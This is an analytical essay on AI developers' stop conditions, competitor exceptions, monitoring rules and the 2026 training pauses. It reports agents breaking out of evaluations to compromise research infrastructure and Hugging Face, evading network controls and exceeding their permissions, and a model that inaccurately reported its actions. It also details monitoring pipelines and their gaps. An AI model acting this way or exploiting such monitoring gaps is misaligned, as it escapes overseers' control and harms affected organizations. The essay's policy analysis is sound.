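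The public evidence pointed in both directions. A week after Anthropic's finding, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, which is a lower level than Anthropic's threshold. Google DeepMind had reported in October that its progress had not sped up significantly. Both facts suggest that Anthropic was ahead. But OpenAI's agents had doubled their success rate on research tasks of two to four hours, from 23% in March to 46% in October. If their odds of success kept growing at the same rate, they would reach about 71% by May 2027:

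odds in March: 0.23 ÷ 0.77 ≈ 0.30

odds in October: 0.46 ÷ 0.54 ≈ 0.85

odds in May: 0.85 × (0.85 ÷ 0.30) ≈ 2.4, or about 71%

This projection is crude, and success on such tasks would not by itself put OpenAI past Anthropic's threshold. But OpenAI is moving fast enough that it is difficult to claim "clear evidence" that it won't cross the threshold soon. The clause therefore probably did not require Anthropic to delay anything in November.

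If Anthropic had found such evidence, it would have had to delay development and release as needed until it could make the strong argument it recommends for automated R&D. That argument would probably require security around RAND's Level 4.

Such a delay would also use up the lead that justified it. Suppose Anthropic were eight months ahead and considered a lead of two months too small to be significant. If it stopped completely while its competitors kept their pace, it would reach that point after

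8 − 2 = 6 months

If it slowed to half speed instead, its lead would shrink by only half a month each month, and the delay could last

6 ÷ 0.5 = 12 months

If the safeguards took nine months to build, the complete stop would end before they were ready, while the slowdown would leave enough time. The slowdown is also risky, because Anthropic's model would keep becoming more capable during those nine months. In either case, Anthropic could eventually go ahead without the strong argument, because the clause stops applying once Anthropic loses its lead.

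Anthropic also has a reason not to look too hard for evidence that it leads, because finding it could oblige the company to delay. But a company preparing to sell shares would like investors to believe it is far ahead. If Anthropic told investors no competitor was close, its board could fairly ask why the clause did not apply.

The commitment about safe competitors would have been no easier to trigger. It requires strong evidence about all of them, so one careless or secretive company is enough to switch it off. If there were four close competitors and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to show strong safety, the chance that all four could would be

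0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Secrecy makes this worse, because competitors have the same reason as Anthropic to hide evidence about their research. Anthropic hopes that companies will invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety, meaning ones that others can understand and check. Without them, two companies could both be willing to slow down but not know that the other was willing too.

### The argument for the change

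Anthropic's main argument is that pausing alone might leave the world less safe than continuing. If its competitors carried on with weak protections, they would set the pace for the industry, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This assumes that the competitors are close enough to take the lead and unlikely to follow Anthropic's example, and that Anthropic does enough good at the frontier to outweigh the risk from its own models. Outsiders can check to some extent how close the competitors are, but a company will always find it easy to believe that its own work does more good than harm.

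Anthropic also says that one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. It cites RAND's conclusion that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. A stop that can end only when a company reaches security it can't achieve alone could last for years. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining its higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the purpose of the policy.

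Uncertain test results were another problem. Anthropic had hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its results fell into what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic also supported a long laboratory trial, whose results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic could apply extra safeguards based on this evidence, but it had little to persuade anyone else to stop.

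Rigid promises can also distort a company's judgement about its own models. If a finding would force Anthropic to pause, everyone who writes or approves the finding has a reason to conclude that the model is just below the threshold. According to GovAI, Anthropic cited this incentive as one of its reasons for rewriting the policy. A policy with gentler consequences might produce more honest risk assessments. Anthropic's November finding under the new policy is consistent with this, though outside reviewers had also pressured the company.

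An unreachable standard can also lead safety staff to spend their time on measures that look like compliance, or on arguing that the standard doesn't apply yet, when they could have reduced more risk elsewhere. A demanding but achievable goal can help a company coordinate its work. Anthropic, for example, credits its old policy with pushing it to develop the filters it needed for ASL-3. It has now replaced the old standards for future models with a published Frontier Safety Roadmap of nonbinding, "ambitious but achievable" goals. It promises to grade itself publicly against these goals and to try to avoid weakening one simply because it can't meet it.

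### The argument against it

The old promise made it embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. GovAI argues that breaking it would have attracted public scrutiny and perhaps regulation, and that a company is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks now that the promise is gone. A pause would also have been a credible warning, because it would have cost Anthropic money. GovAI doubts that people would be as alarmed by a Risk Report in which the company calls the danger unacceptably high and then justifies going ahead.

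The effect of a pause would depend on whether people believed the warning. If governments dismissed it as exaggerated, competitors could gain customers, staff and investment while Anthropic got nothing in return. But Anthropic could make the warning believable in other ways, such as showing governments its evidence before pausing.

People had also relied on the promise. Many readers took it as binding, and according to GovAI, Anthropic failed to correct them. Anyone who joined the company, defended it in public or opposed stricter laws partly because of the promise now has good reason to trust its other commitments less. The exception in the footnote only partly answers this criticism, because it allowed Anthropic to lower its requirements if a dangerous competitor appeared, and Anthropic changed the rules before that happened. Its current policy says that the situation it fears "has not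 yet arisen".

Anthropic could have kept its old promise to pause and used the exception when it needed to. That would have preserved the promise for as long as possible, and competitors might have behaved better than Anthropic feared. But Anthropic would have been telling the public that it would pause while privately planning not to, and its staff would have had to keep preparing for standards the company no longer expected to meet.

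A deeper objection is that a company can't promise much in a document it is free to rewrite. On this view, the old policy only described what Anthropic intended to do, and the rewrite made that clear. A reliable stop condition would therefore need someone outside the company to enforce it. The EU Code of Practice comes closer to this. Companies that sign it agree to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic has signed the Code, so dropping the promise from its voluntary policy did not release it from the Code's commitment. But the company still decides what is acceptable, subject to questions from the European Commission.

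Another problem with the idea that careful developers must keep up with careless ones is that a developer is careful only as long as it acts carefully. If Anthropic matched a reckless competitor's speed and safeguards to stay in front, it would matter much less which of them was in front. Anthropic can answer that it keeps safeguards its competitors might drop and uses its position to do research they would not do. That answer becomes weaker each time Anthropic cites competitors as a reason to do less.

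The change may also spread to other companies. GovAI notes that many modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's and worries that they will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding Anthropic's new reports. Each company could then cite the others as justification. Anthropic's reasoning also suggests that, if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should campaign hard for rules that bind everyone. GovAI thinks Anthropic's efforts have fallen short of this.

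GovAI's reviewers were at first rather negative about Anthropic's rewrite of its framework but became more positive as they studied it. They had never thought it likely that Anthropic would pause. They set out three options: keep the promise to pause and follow it, keep the promise but use the exception, or openly drop the promise and add other protections. They prefer the third option because relying on the exception would tempt Anthropic to understate how much risk it was adding, and because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise a company won't keep.

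That is a good argument for dropping promises Anthropic could not have kept, but not for dropping so much. Anthropic alone might be unable to defend its weights against a powerful state, but it can certainly refuse to sell a model. The danger of falling behind in research is mainly a reason to keep developing models, which a company can do without releasing them. A promise not to release a model would still cost Anthropic income that pays for research. GovAI suggests cheaper promises, such as a minimum number of staff for safety goals or board approval before Anthropic releases any model above a certain capability level.

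### Marginal risk and OpenAI's clause for competitors

Exceptions for competitors all depend on the same calculation. Suppose three companies have models that could help with the same kind of attack, and attackers need only one poorly protected model. With no such model available, the chance of a successful attack in a given year is 1%. With one or more available, it is 5%. Once two companies have released their models, the third adds no risk by releasing its own:

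5% − 5% = 0

Each of the three can make this calculation about the other two. Yet together they have raised the risk by four percentage points:

5% − 1% = 4 percentage points

The calculation is right for each company if the other two won't change their plans. It is wrong if one company's restraint would persuade another to hold back or give a government time to act. The first company to release also can't use it as an excuse, because its release accounts for the entire increase.

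OpenAI tries to limit how far this reasoning can go. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, and OpenAI can rigorously confirm this. The adjustment applies only to the capability area concerned, so a poorly protected hacking model would not justify weaker safeguards for biology. OpenAI must also meet three conditions:

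- It finds that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

These conditions are useful because they let outsiders see when OpenAI has used the exception. The first condition is weaker than it looks because, in the example above, each company could honestly find that its own release added nothing.

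OpenAI can also take competitors into account without using this clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including other companies' models and what is publicly known about their safeguards. The three conditions do not apply to this step. The group could therefore accept weaker safeguards because a competitor's model was already available, and OpenAI might never announce the adjustment. OpenAI could close this gap by requiring the same announcement whenever another company's model affects the group's recommendation.

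Google DeepMind puts even fewer limits on its use of the argument. It can treat a competitor's poorly protected model as a reason to release its own, without announcing this or staying above the competitor's standard. It looks at the whole industry because, it says, some safeguards lose much of their social value if other developers don't adopt them. This is less true of a company's control over its own misaligned model, which could do damage inside the company whatever other developers had done.

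The three companies also differ in which of their competitors' models count. In its release decisions, Google DeepMind considers models that are already public. OpenAI's exception also covers systems that a competitor has developed but not released, although these would be much harder to confirm. Anthropic also considers what a competitor will "soon" develop. Considering future models gives a company time to prepare, but it also means that whether the company must delay its own model can depend on a forecast about a competitor's.

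### Stopping one task

A company can also stop a single task while the rest of its work continues. OpenAI introduced a rule for this in August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack and its own early results for Astra. The rule applies to a running activity that appears to have broken an important security boundary (OpenAI, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026).

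The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small piece of text a model processes or produces at each step. They pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, any reasoning they can read and the whole sequence of events. The investigators check for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

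OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of an activity raising concern. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, so an agent might work for about an hour before anyone stopped it. An hour is short compared with the 29 hours Astra needed to break out of a browser in testing, but an agent that already had access to sensitive files could copy many of them in that time.

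This rule is unusually complete because it has a trigger, a named activity, a deadline and specific teams that must act. OpenAI applies the monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools, and to every use of Astra with tools. The rule is less clear about whether staff can restart a paused activity once they have explained the alert, or only after they have fixed its cause.

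The rule also favours caution more than most promises about whole models do. Doubt is enough to stop the task, while under Anthropic's current policy, doubt about competitors means that the company doesn't have to delay. The cost of a mistake explains much of the difference. Suppose OpenAI gets 40 serious alerts in a week and only one is real. If staff paused all 40 tasks for three hours each, they would lose

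40 × 3 = 120 task-hours

A large company can easily absorb that loss. If it halted all work on a major model after every alert, it would lose far more, and staff would feel strong pressure to dismiss them.

OpenAI's rule still depends on people, because teams are only "expected" to pause the activity. The automatic pause in OpenAI's September training guidelines applies when nobody answers an alert, for example overnight, but not when a researcher acknowledges the alert and lets a valuable run continue while investigating. The rule that staff must clear the alert or stop the run is still necessary for that case.

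Stopping a task also leaves the model unchanged. If Heron tried to steal passwords during a coding task, staff could stop that task within the hour, but thousands of other copies of Heron might be running with the same tendency. OpenAI's September guidelines partly address this with plans to pause every affected training run. But the August rule sets no number of confirmed violations at which OpenAI must stop using the model altogether, so the company could comply by stopping one dangerous task after another without ever considering whether to keep running the model.

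## When companies have stopped or slowed

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly held back models or slowed work on them, and OpenAI twice halted training. Comparing these decisions with the companies' frameworks helps show whether the written stop conditions had any effect.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Only selected organizations could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to secure their own software. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, according to the announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

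*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, examined the public evidence and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting software flaws, but that its practical advantage at finding them was unclear. The restriction was still reasonable, because attackers can do a lot of damage with flaws that others have already found.

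Anthropic's framework has no threshold for cyberattacks, so it did not require the restriction. The company relied on its general freedom to hold back a model. Someone who had read the policy closely could not have predicted the decision.

### What the Hugging Face break-in exposed

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see everything they could do.

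The Preparedness Framework barely covered this situation. The model in the break-in was unreleased, so the release requirements did not apply, and OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The framework did require protection against misalignment when a model rated High for cyber capability was in large-scale internal use, but OpenAI could argue that a safety test is not "use". Yet testing a model with its safeguards turned down may be the most dangerous thing a company does with it. Based on later testing, OpenAI believes that the safeguards it used for released models at the time would have prevented the attack.

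Monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work, and did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had not monitored the model in the break-in because it underestimated what the model could do. Any framework that bases protection on measured ability has this weakness, since the models a company underestimates get the least protection.

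Like OpenAI, Anthropic had this problem. It said in July that three of its models had gained unauthorized access to real organizations during misconfigured evaluations.

### What OpenAI stopped in July and August

Immediately after the break-in, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited and secure way to execute code, then decided separately whether each kind of work could resume.

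OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Meanwhile, it strengthened its research environments, had testers attack them and extended its monitoring. In its August 18 announcement, OpenAI gave both the break-in and the early results for Astra as reasons for slowing down. But *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that the pause began in July. OpenAI did not conclude until the night of August 6 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, so that conclusion cannot have started the pause.

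It did lead to a different stop on August 7, when OpenAI paused all internal activities involving Astra that did not meet its new security controls. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, "as required by the company's preparedness framework".

Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said the Astra delay might be the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of cyber concerns. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview for a similar reason four months earlier, but that model was already finished.

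Eleven days after the Astra finding, OpenAI still had to move a significant number of research jobs to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which made sense because it needed that research to end the pause. Safety lead Mia Glaese described the situation as "very far from everything running back to normal," according to Constantin.

OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer. It first wanted to use smaller training runs and tests to check how the models behaved, whether the safeguards worked and whether there was enough evidence of alignment. It restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs. In its September 1 announcement, OpenAI did not say which results had justified the restart or what result would have prevented it.

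OpenAI paused work, tightened security and then restarted a run intended for future versions of Astra. Four days after the restart, it announced that Astra was Critical, the rating that triggers the framework's clause on halting development. OpenAI deserves credit for acting before the rating was final. But this sequence gives little evidence of how the clause would affect OpenAI if it rated a model Critical while in a hurry to continue.

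### The second training pause

OpenAI paused training of its latest models again on September 25. Condon writes that the company had disclosed hours earlier that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents went beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. In one case, agents found public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere on the internet. The incidents did not appear to expose confidential information.

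*OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper 北京商报, describes a more immediate cause. On September 20, an agent in a restricted environment got around its network controls and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it 3 minutes later, within the 30-minute target OpenAI had set in August. The broader pause began five days later and covered training, evaluations and runs in which the models used tools. Customers could still use ChatGPT and OpenAI's other products.

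OpenAI also decided to abandon the affected training run and start a new one with more alignment training, according to the same article. Unlike a pause, this discards some or all of the computing work already done, but it may be safer. The agent had escaped even though its training penalized such behaviour, so continuing the same run might have preserved the problem.

OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to pause again. This condition is vague, since even one minor new safeguard would be "additional". The framework arguably required the pause if the affected models were Astra or its successors. It requires adequate safeguards during the development of a Critical model, and an escape is evidence that the safeguards are inadequate.

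### GPT-6.1 Astra

Three days after the second pause began, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model had done worse than its predecessor both on tests of whether it did only what it had permission to do and on tests of whether it accurately reported what it had done. These weaknesses are especially dangerous together, because a model that exceeds its permissions and hides it is difficult to correct.

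The Preparedness Framework has no threshold for misalignment, but a new version of Astra would presumably have to meet the alignment standard OpenAI had set for the first one. So there is a good argument that the framework, as OpenAI had applied it to Astra, ruled out the release.

Comparison with the earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, is a weak standard on its own, because a new model could match it on alignment and still be unsafe. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) cites a report that the UK's AI Security Institute published the same day. The institute found that GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations at a higher rate than OpenAI's previous models. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets it had described as real.

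The decision came one day before OpenAI's developer conference and led some users to say they would switch to Anthropic. Jackson gives OpenAI "a fair bit of credit" for it, but objects that a private company should not be making the decision at all, because competitors may take advantage of the delay and OpenAI has a financial incentive to decide differently next time. Jackson is unconvinced by suspicions that OpenAI was advertising how powerful its technology was, partly because investors had recently reacted badly to talk of unsafe models.

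OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra but said it would use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6 while it worked on the safety problems. It released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 50 days after confirming that it had shelved the earlier model. Other models in the GPT-6.1 series went ahead, and OpenAI published safety documentation for one of them, GPT-6.1 Terra, on October 26.

### OpenAI's plan to go beyond its framework

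OpenAI said in August that it needed a broader approach, one that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". It promised to revise the framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and release, and to involve outside organizations. It said it would now require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reports that OpenAI denied the changes were simply a reaction to the break-in and described them as part of a general tightening as models became more capable.

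OpenAI had not posted a revised framework on its safety page by November 9. On November 18, it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards during research, internal use and public release. In it, OpenAI said that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The document is not a new version of the framework, but it covers some topics the framework had missed.

Under the new arrangements, OpenAI trains models in environments without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to do so, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), an article on a Japanese news site. The 35 seconds begin when someone gives the instruction. If detection and notification took as long as they did on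 September 20, and the reviewers decided immediately, the whole process would take

15 minutes + 3 minutes + 35 seconds ≈ 19 minutes

Faster shutdown controls therefore save little time unless detection also becomes faster or the system stops the work by itself.

These rules may be stricter than anything in the 2025 framework, but they are scattered. To work out when OpenAI must stop, a reader has to combine the framework with announcements from August, September and November.

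### Anthropic's slowdown in November

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several delays and restrictions in Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. They affect different stages of a model's life:

- Pretraining: Anthropic delayed this stage of its next model, in which the model learns from a very large body of data, by at least six weeks, from November to January.
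- Internal use: it limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- Research: as an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones.
- General release: it paused the release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, the software that detects dangerous requests.

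Some news coverage conflated these decisions. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes the six weeks as a delay in releasing the model, and its headline does not mention pretraining. The pause in general releases is a separate decision with no fixed end date.

Amodei said Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights. No incident had prompted the delay. The company acted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", according to a passage quoted in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

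Anthropic could extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). These moves may matter more than the delay, because staff who move permanently can keep improving the safeguards after training resumes.

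Twenty days earlier, Anthropic had met its automated R&D threshold, which made its clause about being in the lead relevant. But in the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that leading American developers are "rarely more than a few months apart", so Anthropic probably did not consider itself bound by the clause. Amodei instead presented the company's actions as first steps towards following the principles he wanted Congress to enact.

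The pause in general releases matches a commitment in the policy more closely, because Anthropic promises there to keep its protections against known weapons at least as strong as ASL-3. If its classifiers had fallen below that level for new models, it would have had to improve them. Amodei explained that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This suggests a higher standard than the policy's minimum, though he may have meant that the old level of protection no longer worked on stronger models.

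### How much time the delays bought

The effect of the pretraining delay on AI progress is probably small. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that it will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days (Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. As a share of the six weeks, the estimate is between

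2 ÷ 42 ≈ 5% and 3 ÷ 42 ≈ 7%

The figure is low because staff can still improve algorithms and run smaller experiments during the delay. The next model may therefore be better when its pretraining begins.

The 14-day wait could have a larger effect because it applies to every new frontier model. In the group's forecasting model, keeping the wait throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

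Amodei wants the law to require an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Lifland assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, and calls the estimates highly uncertain.

Amodei describes six weeks as "very substantial" in such a close race. This is compatible with Lifland's estimate, since a delay can reduce one company's lead without changing much for the world. A delay can also have benefits beyond the number of days it postpones capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous models arrive on the same date.

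Outsiders also have to trust that the delay is real. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have used the time and computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. The six METR staff with employee-like access could provide better evidence by comparing Anthropic's earlier training schedule with what it does in December and January.

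Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading on November 19, rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, according to Nolan. Investors did not seem to treat the announcement as costly, which makes it harder to use the delay as proof that the company will accept a large loss for safety, although the shares may have risen for other reasons.

### Did the frameworks cause the stops?

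The table compares the main cases. The last column shows whether the text of the company's framework required the action.

| Case | What stopped | How long | What prompted it | Who decided | What ended it, or would end it | Required by the framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | General release | About two months, until a similar model's release | Hacking ability | Anthropic | Safeguards for the similar model | No |
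| Research runs, July | Runs that could execute code or reach the internet | Varied | Hugging Face break-in | OpenAI | Stronger controls for each kind of work | No clause for incidents |
| Reinforcement learning, from July | Training of models intended for release | Two weeks | Mainly the break-in | OpenAI | Stronger isolation and monitoring | No clause for incidents |
| Largest reinforcement learning run | That run | Until August 28 | The break-in and early Astra results | OpenAI | New safety and security requirements | Arguably, after August 7 |
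| Astra, from August 7 | Work that missed the new security controls | Varied | Possible Critical cyber capabilities | OpenAI | Meeting those controls | Largely, though the rating was not final |
| Latest models, from September 25 | Training, evaluations and tool use | No fixed period | Agents exceeding their limits | OpenAI | Confidence in additional safeguards | Arguably |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Release | Permanent; successor after 50 days | Poor alignment results | OpenAI | A different model | Arguably |
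| New frontier models, autumn | General release | No fixed period | Weak misuse classifiers | Anthropic | Better classifiers | Unclear |
| One frontier model, autumn | Full internal use | Not specified | Unfinished testing and controls | Anthropic | Further testing and stronger controls | No |
| Next model, November | Pretraining | At least six weeks | A higher safety standard | Anthropic | Satisfactory progress | Probably not |
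| Each new frontier model | Use in capabilities research | 14 days | Concern about AI improving its successors | Anthropic | End of the waiting period | No |

If frameworks caused stops, companies would usually stop after finding that a model had crossed a threshold, and would stop the activities the framework names. The pause in Astra work on August 7 fits this pattern best. OpenAI acted within a day of its finding and cited the framework when explaining the decision. But the break-in a few weeks earlier had given the company a strong separate reason to tighten security, so it might have paused the work without the framework.

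The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* cites OpenAI's tighter controls on biology as an earlier example of the framework "biting". OpenAI dates that episode to June 2025, when its models were approaching the framework's High capability level. It describes stronger safeguards and more testing but no pause, so the episode is better evidence that a framework can make a company prepare than that it can make one stop.

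The alternative explanation is that leaders stop when they choose to and cite the framework afterwards. The first part fits most of the cases, since the companies mostly reacted to incidents, disappointing tests or their own view that progress was too fast. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it "is a good time to slow down", which is a judgement about circumstances rather than a threshold. None of OpenAI's announcements of August 7, August 18 and September 1 mentions the Safety Advisory Group, so outsiders cannot tell whether the group recommended the stops.

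The idea that leaders mainly wanted to make discretionary decisions look like obligations fits the evidence less well, because they often did not cite their frameworks when they could have. OpenAI said its framework needed to go further, and Amodei pointed to laws that do not yet exist.

Frameworks probably have an indirect effect on decisions to stop or slow down. OpenAI had a written definition of Critical, so its staff knew which results to look for and could act on them overnight instead of debating whether they were alarming. A written definition makes a quick decision easier to justify inside a company, though Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview without one.

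The public record also leaves out the cases that would best test the frameworks. Companies have good reasons to announce that they have paused a model, but little reason to disclose that they continued when their framework required a pause.

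## Whether the stop conditions are sufficient

A stop condition protects people only if it triggers before a model can do serious harm, the company obeys it, and obeying it keeps the risk acceptably low. The company that built Heron, the invented model from earlier examples, could fail on any of these points. Its testers might miss Heron's ability to help with a pathogen, and the company could then release the model without breaking a rule. The company might find the ability and release Heron anyway. Or it might stop, add every safeguard its framework required, and then release Heron when it still posed more risk than most people would accept.

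### How outsiders have graded the frameworks

Outside assessors have mostly graded what the companies wrote, because that is the easiest evidence to get. SaferAI, a French risk-management nonprofit, has rated AI companies since 2024. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) covered the July 2025 ratings, in which even companies known for stressing safety did badly.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) set out SaferAI's method and scores in full in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% on one it meets in an exemplary way. It loses marks for words such as "may". Two researchers gave the first scores and two others checked them.

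Anthropic came first with 34%, OpenAI second with 33% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because the standard is high, since the older industries developed their practices over decades. But a company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its competitors would score 54%, three times the median. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped to write G42's framework, which came third.

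The total is a poor guide to stop conditions. It is the average of four dimensions, and Anthropic did best in the two least related to when a company must stop, risk treatment (41%) and governance (49%):

(26 + 21 + 41 + 49) ÷ 4 ≈ 34

Anthropic scored 21% in risk analysis and evaluation, which covers thresholds and halting, behind OpenAI and Meta. No company scored above 50% on the one criterion that covers halting. OpenAI lost marks because it did not say whether it would withdraw a model it had already released. xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system.

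The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more than safety frameworks. For the summer edition, seven expert reviewers graded nine companies using 37 indicators in six domains, with evidence up to June 3, 2026. Each reviewer graded the domains they knew best and chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. It got a B- for its safety framework, although one reviewer thought its retreat from pausing had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other reviewers credited its detailed thresholds, its Responsible Scaling Officer and its provisions for outside review.

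| Company | SaferAI: whole framework | SaferAI: risk analysis and evaluation | SaferAI: halting | Future of Life Institute: frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% | 50% | B- |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% | 50% | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | 27% | 50% | C- |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% | 25% or less | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% | 25% or less | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% | 25% or less | Not graded |
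| xAI | 16% | 21% | 50% | D |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% | 25% or less | Not graded |

The columns describe different versions of some frameworks. SaferAI graded Google DeepMind's version 3.0 and Anthropic's version 2.2, which had the most detailed stop condition of any framework. Anthropic's current version would probably score lower on halting. The institute also used SaferAI's indicators for frameworks and drew on its evidence, so the two gradings' agreement that Anthropic and OpenAI lead is weaker confirmation than two separate studies would give.

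### Does OpenAI's framework guarantee anything?

In *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) used affordance theory, which studies the actions an object makes easier or harder for particular people. A speed bump discourages fast driving, while a locked gate prevents entry. They sorted the framework's provisions by strength, from those that "allow" an action, to those that "encourage" or "request" it, to those that "demand" it. A provision counts as a demand only if nobody can work around it.

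Researchers compared OpenAI's framework with a published list of 24 categories of AI risk. Based on the framework's three Tracked Categories, they concluded that it requests tests for some risks in three of the 24 categories but requires no tests. They also concluded that it encourages the release of models with "Medium" capabilities and allows the chief executive to release more dangerous ones.

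The first finding is less damning than it sounds, partly because the 24 categories include unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which OpenAI never meant this framework to cover. The definition also makes the absence of demands almost inevitable. The head of a private company can work around nearly any policy the company wrote for itself, so every voluntary framework would probably fail the same test.

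OpenAI dropped its two lowest levels in 2025 because they had played no practical role, and its framework requires no extra safeguards below High. The finding about "Medium" models depends on interpreting this as encouragement to release them, as Coggins and colleagues do. It could equally mean that OpenAI considers these models safe enough not to need a rule.

The analysis is most useful where it traces a specific way to bypass the safeguards, using the chief executive's power over the Safety Advisory Group. Coggins and colleagues conclude that only the board's safety committee could hold the chief executive to account. This check is now stronger than the one they examined, because a month after they published in September 2025, OpenAI agreed with California's attorney general that the committee could halt a release.

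### What grading a text cannot show

A company can ignore a good framework or take precautions that its framework doesn't require. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document that normally reports test results, although its framework committed it to sharing such results. Anthropic's framework had no threshold for cyberattacks when the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview, so someone grading the framework's text would not have given Anthropic credit for the restriction.

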